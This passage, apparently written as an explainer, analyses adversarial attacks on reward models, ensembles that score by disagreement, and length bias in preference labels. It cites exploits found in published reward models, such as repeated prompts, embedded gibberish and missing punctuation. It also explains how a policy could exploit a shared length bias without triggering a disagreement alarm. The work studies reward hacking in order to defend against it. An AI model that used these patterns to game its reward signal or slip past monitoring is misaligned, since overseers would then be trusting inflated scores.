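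In a synthetic test, the reward models R₁ and R₂ shared a Llama backbone and differed only in the order of their training data. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if R₁ rated the response above average while its gold score fell in roughly the bottom 2.5% for ordinary responses. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, taking the best of four attempts at each. So a search can find large errors that one member of a fine-tune ensemble makes and another does not.

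The large weight on R₂ is essential. On the training prompts, success fell from 93% to 16% when the two models had equal weight. A big difference between two scores often means only that one model scores a response as good and the other as excellent.

In the same experiment, disagreement between R₁ and R₂ had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the attacker's responses. The attacker looks for responses that R₂ scores very low, so the second correlation mostly reflects that those low scores were correct. An alarm might therefore work better if it were triggered by a few extreme disagreement values rather than a small rise in the average, although a policy in ordinary training doesn't seek out disagreement as the attacker does.

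#### What the attacks found in published models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models, this time with a different reward model as R₂. Human annotators confirmed that the attack response was worse than the ordinary one in 100% of cases for a Gemma-based model from Skywork, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model hardly worked on the others. This is encouraging for mixed ensembles, but the search itself favours such attacks because it rewards responses that R₂ scores low.

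The results from the language models that checked the attacks hint at the opposite. For the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, far below the human annotators' 83%. On the other two targets, Llama 405B confirmed 99% and 82%, in line with the annotators. It seems to have missed the flaws mainly when the reward model came from its own family, which is consistent with a shared blind spot. But this is only one reward model, and a verdict counted only if the judge gave it in both orders, so inconsistent verdicts could also have lowered the rate.

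#### Whether the search reaches shared errors

Write the two scores as before, R₁ = q + c + u₁ and R₂ = q + c + u₂, with quality q, shared error c and private errors u₁ and u₂. The attacker's objective becomes

R₁ − λR₂ = −(λ − 1)(q + c) + u₁ − λu₂.

The attacker's objective depends on quality and shared error only through their sum, q + c, and rises as that sum falls. With λ = 10, a worthless padded answer that both models score at 3 gives an objective of 3 − 30 = −27. Gibberish that R₁ scores at 3 and R₂ at −2 gives 3 + 20 = 23. The search therefore avoids errors that both models share, just as it avoids good answers. Bukharin and colleagues concede that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

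When the attacks stop succeeding after two rounds, the search can no longer find responses that the two models score differently, but both would still give the padded answer a 3. Choosing R₂ from another model family lets the search find more errors, because R₂ then lacks some of the errors that R₁ shares with models in its own family.

In the synthetic experiment, retraining raised the policy's peak gold score only slightly, but it greatly reduced the later decline, and the policy's answers showed little of the usual growth in length. With outside judges in place of a gold model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. These gains come from removing errors that only one of the reward models makes, which should also make disagreement less useful as a warning. Each round trains R₁ to reject what R₂ rejects, including any good responses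 that R₂ underrates. The two models should then disagree less, and more of the remaining error will be shared.

### Different backbones, same labels

All of these methods vary the model, which may not help if the error is in the labels. Suppose that raters prefer an answer with 100 useless extra words 55% of the time. Bradley-Terry training then pushes every reward model, whatever its backbone, towards scoring that answer log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If the members' scores keep rising linearly with the number of extra words, an answer with 1,000 useless extra words gets 2 extra points, and each member predicts that raters will prefer it to the shorter answer 88% of the time.

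Training on more comparisons makes the members agree more closely on this bias. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that more comparisons gradually remove errors inherited from pretraining but leave the raters' errors, which the members share whatever their backbones. This would explain why Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles didn't stop summaries from growing longer.

Using different backbones could still matter for answers much longer than any in the comparisons. The labels don't determine the scores at those lengths, so one model family's scores might keep rising linearly with length while another's level off. Disagreement would then appear, but only after the policy had gone well past the lengths the raters saw. A policy that stays within that range could exploit the length bias without causing any disagreement.

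The remaining option is to vary the labels. Training members on different random halves of one dataset won't achieve this, because each half contains the same 55%. New raters may help more. On Kohli's three datasets, the effective number of independent human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine language models. But people share biases too, and Goel and colleagues note that human annotators sometimes have the same biases as language-model judges, such as a preference for verbose text. Replacing human labels with a language model's, or the reverse, could therefore leave the preference for length in place.

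A developer could instead train one member on comparisons chosen to contradict the bias, with padded answers labelled as worse. Pairs of equal length wouldn't be enough, because without a difference in length to train on, the effect of length on the member's scores would stay as the backbone had set it. A member that had learned where length stops helping would restore the early warning in the toy case above. However, a developer who already knows about the bias could train every member on the same comparisons and correct the scores directly. Developers can't build such a dataset for a bias that nobody has noticed yet.
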